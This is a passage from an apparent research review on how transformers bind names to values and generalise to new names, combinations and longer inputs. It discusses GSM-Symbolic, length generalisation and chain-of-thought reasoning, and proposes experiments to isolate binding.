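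Binding reduces the number of unfamiliar inputs in the same way. When the model replaces `f` with 17, the MLP can process `f+19` as the familiar sum 17+19. On this view, binding helps with recombination, but as one of several ways to convert a new problem into a form familiar to the later layers. A memory-like component could then give the right answer to a problem that was new to the network as a whole.

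### Changed names and numbers

Researchers testing pretrained language models can't control the training data as closely, so they usually change surface details of familiar problems. A model that binds properly should handle a new name as easily as an old one. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by taking 100 school-level word problems from a public benchmark and writing 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

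Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of these models and found much weaker evidence. Only eight showed a statistically significant change, though at the usual 5% threshold about one would be expected to by chance. The new versions also contained larger numbers, although the original study had said the range did not increase much. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

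They then varied the format of the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models had trouble:

- Gemma-2B still did significantly worse on the new versions when the examples were merely reworded, but not when they first listed the given quantities and the goal. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble keeping values attached to objects, and that writing them down helped.
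- Phi-2 no longer had the problem when it wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably with calculation.
- Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B did significantly worse only with the original prompt, which fits reliance on patterns from training.

Only the diagnosis for Gemma-2B concerns binding directly. It is tentative because an effect can be significant in one format and not in another without differing much between them, and because Długosz and colleagues did not look inside the model. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The changed-name tests are no longer good evidence that language models in general can't handle new names, but success with new names doesn't identify the mechanism, so the tests leave open whether binding is what improves generalisation.

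### Longer inputs

Generalisation to longer inputs varies greatly even when the architecture stays the same. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) tests transformers on inputs longer than those in training, partly with the retrieval tasks of RULER. With standard training, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Training without weight decay delayed the peak to 44,000 steps and raised the RULER score by 55%, but by the end of training, accuracy had fallen to almost half its maximum. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped considerably.

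Attention can't explain differences between networks that all have it. The paper's explanation is that the models overfit to the length of their training inputs. A network could learn to look up names correctly and still rely on positions in a way that works only up to that length. Weight decay can favour a general solution in grokking but does harm here, which is also a reason not to treat generalisation as a single phenomenon.

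Scale doesn't explain this kind of generalisation well either. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that in many cases neither model size nor the number of training examples is the deciding factor. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, show in theory that longer training examples can be exponentially more efficient than additional short ones. Chains of variables illustrate why, since a million programs with chains of at most three links would all fit the rule "follow up to three links, then stop", while one program with a four-link chain would rule it out.

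### What written reasoning adds

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which changes what a test measures. A network that can follow only four links in a single pass can solve a chain of 20 links in five rounds if it writes down the value after each round. No round is then longer than those it trained on.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that generalising reliably to much longer inputs remains hard, even with carefully adjusted training. But its transformers could write far longer reasoning on Sudoku puzzles than they had trained on. They worked in segments and summarised their progress, so each segment stayed about as long as in training while the total length varied by orders of magnitude. The paper describes this as significantly simpler than generalising to longer inputs.

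The network has to handle each segment very reliably, because errors add up. If it gets each segment right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes five segments correctly 95% of the time, but 1,000 segments almost never. To complete 1,000 segments correctly 90% of the time, it needs about 99.99% accuracy on each. Success on very long problems is therefore evidence that the network handles each segment reliably or corrects its errors well, but not that it performs a long chain of lookups internally.

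A network that reasons in writing still needs binding. To continue from `b=3`, it has to find that line and retrieve the 3 when it next needs `b`, but it doesn't have to hold many links internally at once. The word problems of GSM-Symbolic also came with step-by-step worked solutions, so they too test the network and its written steps together. Only comparing the same model with and without written steps could separate their effects.

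### An experiment that would isolate binding

A direct test of the causal claim would independently vary whether a network can match names and whether the data require it to. The networks would be transformers of equal size, trained for equally long on the same number of programs. In half of them, attention scores would depend only on position, so a head could not search for a name. Any variable could hold any number in one version of the data, while in the other each variable would have its own range of numbers, so the network could answer a question about `b` by picking the only number in the program from `b`'s range. Soni and colleagues used a similar control for registers.

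Suppose matching raises accuracy on new combinations from 60% to 95% when the data require binding, but only from 88% to 90% when they don't. The gain is 33 points larger when binding is required, which is hard to attribute to size, hardware or easier training in general. If matching added 35 points in both cases, it would be helping for some reason other than binding.

The comparison is fair only if all the networks fit their training data equally well. Otherwise, low accuracy on new combinations could just mean that a network had not learned the task. The researchers would also have to check by interchange intervention that the networks with matching use it to bind. Soni and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture and high accuracy can differ in this. Because of such differences, researchers could also run a second test with the architecture and data fixed. They could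 train many copies from different starting weights, measure how strongly each one binds, and see whether this predicts accuracy on unseen symbols, new combinations and longer inputs.

In language models, it is harder to control which text requires binding, but researchers can control which tokens a model learns from. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a way to suppress copying in models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters by excluding from the loss the tokens that an induction head could predict. An experiment on binding would instead exclude tokens that depend on a lookup by name, such as "Ann" in the answer to "Who loves pie?". For a comparison model, researchers would exclude the same number of equally difficult tokens of other kinds, so that the amount of training could not explain any difference in generalisation.
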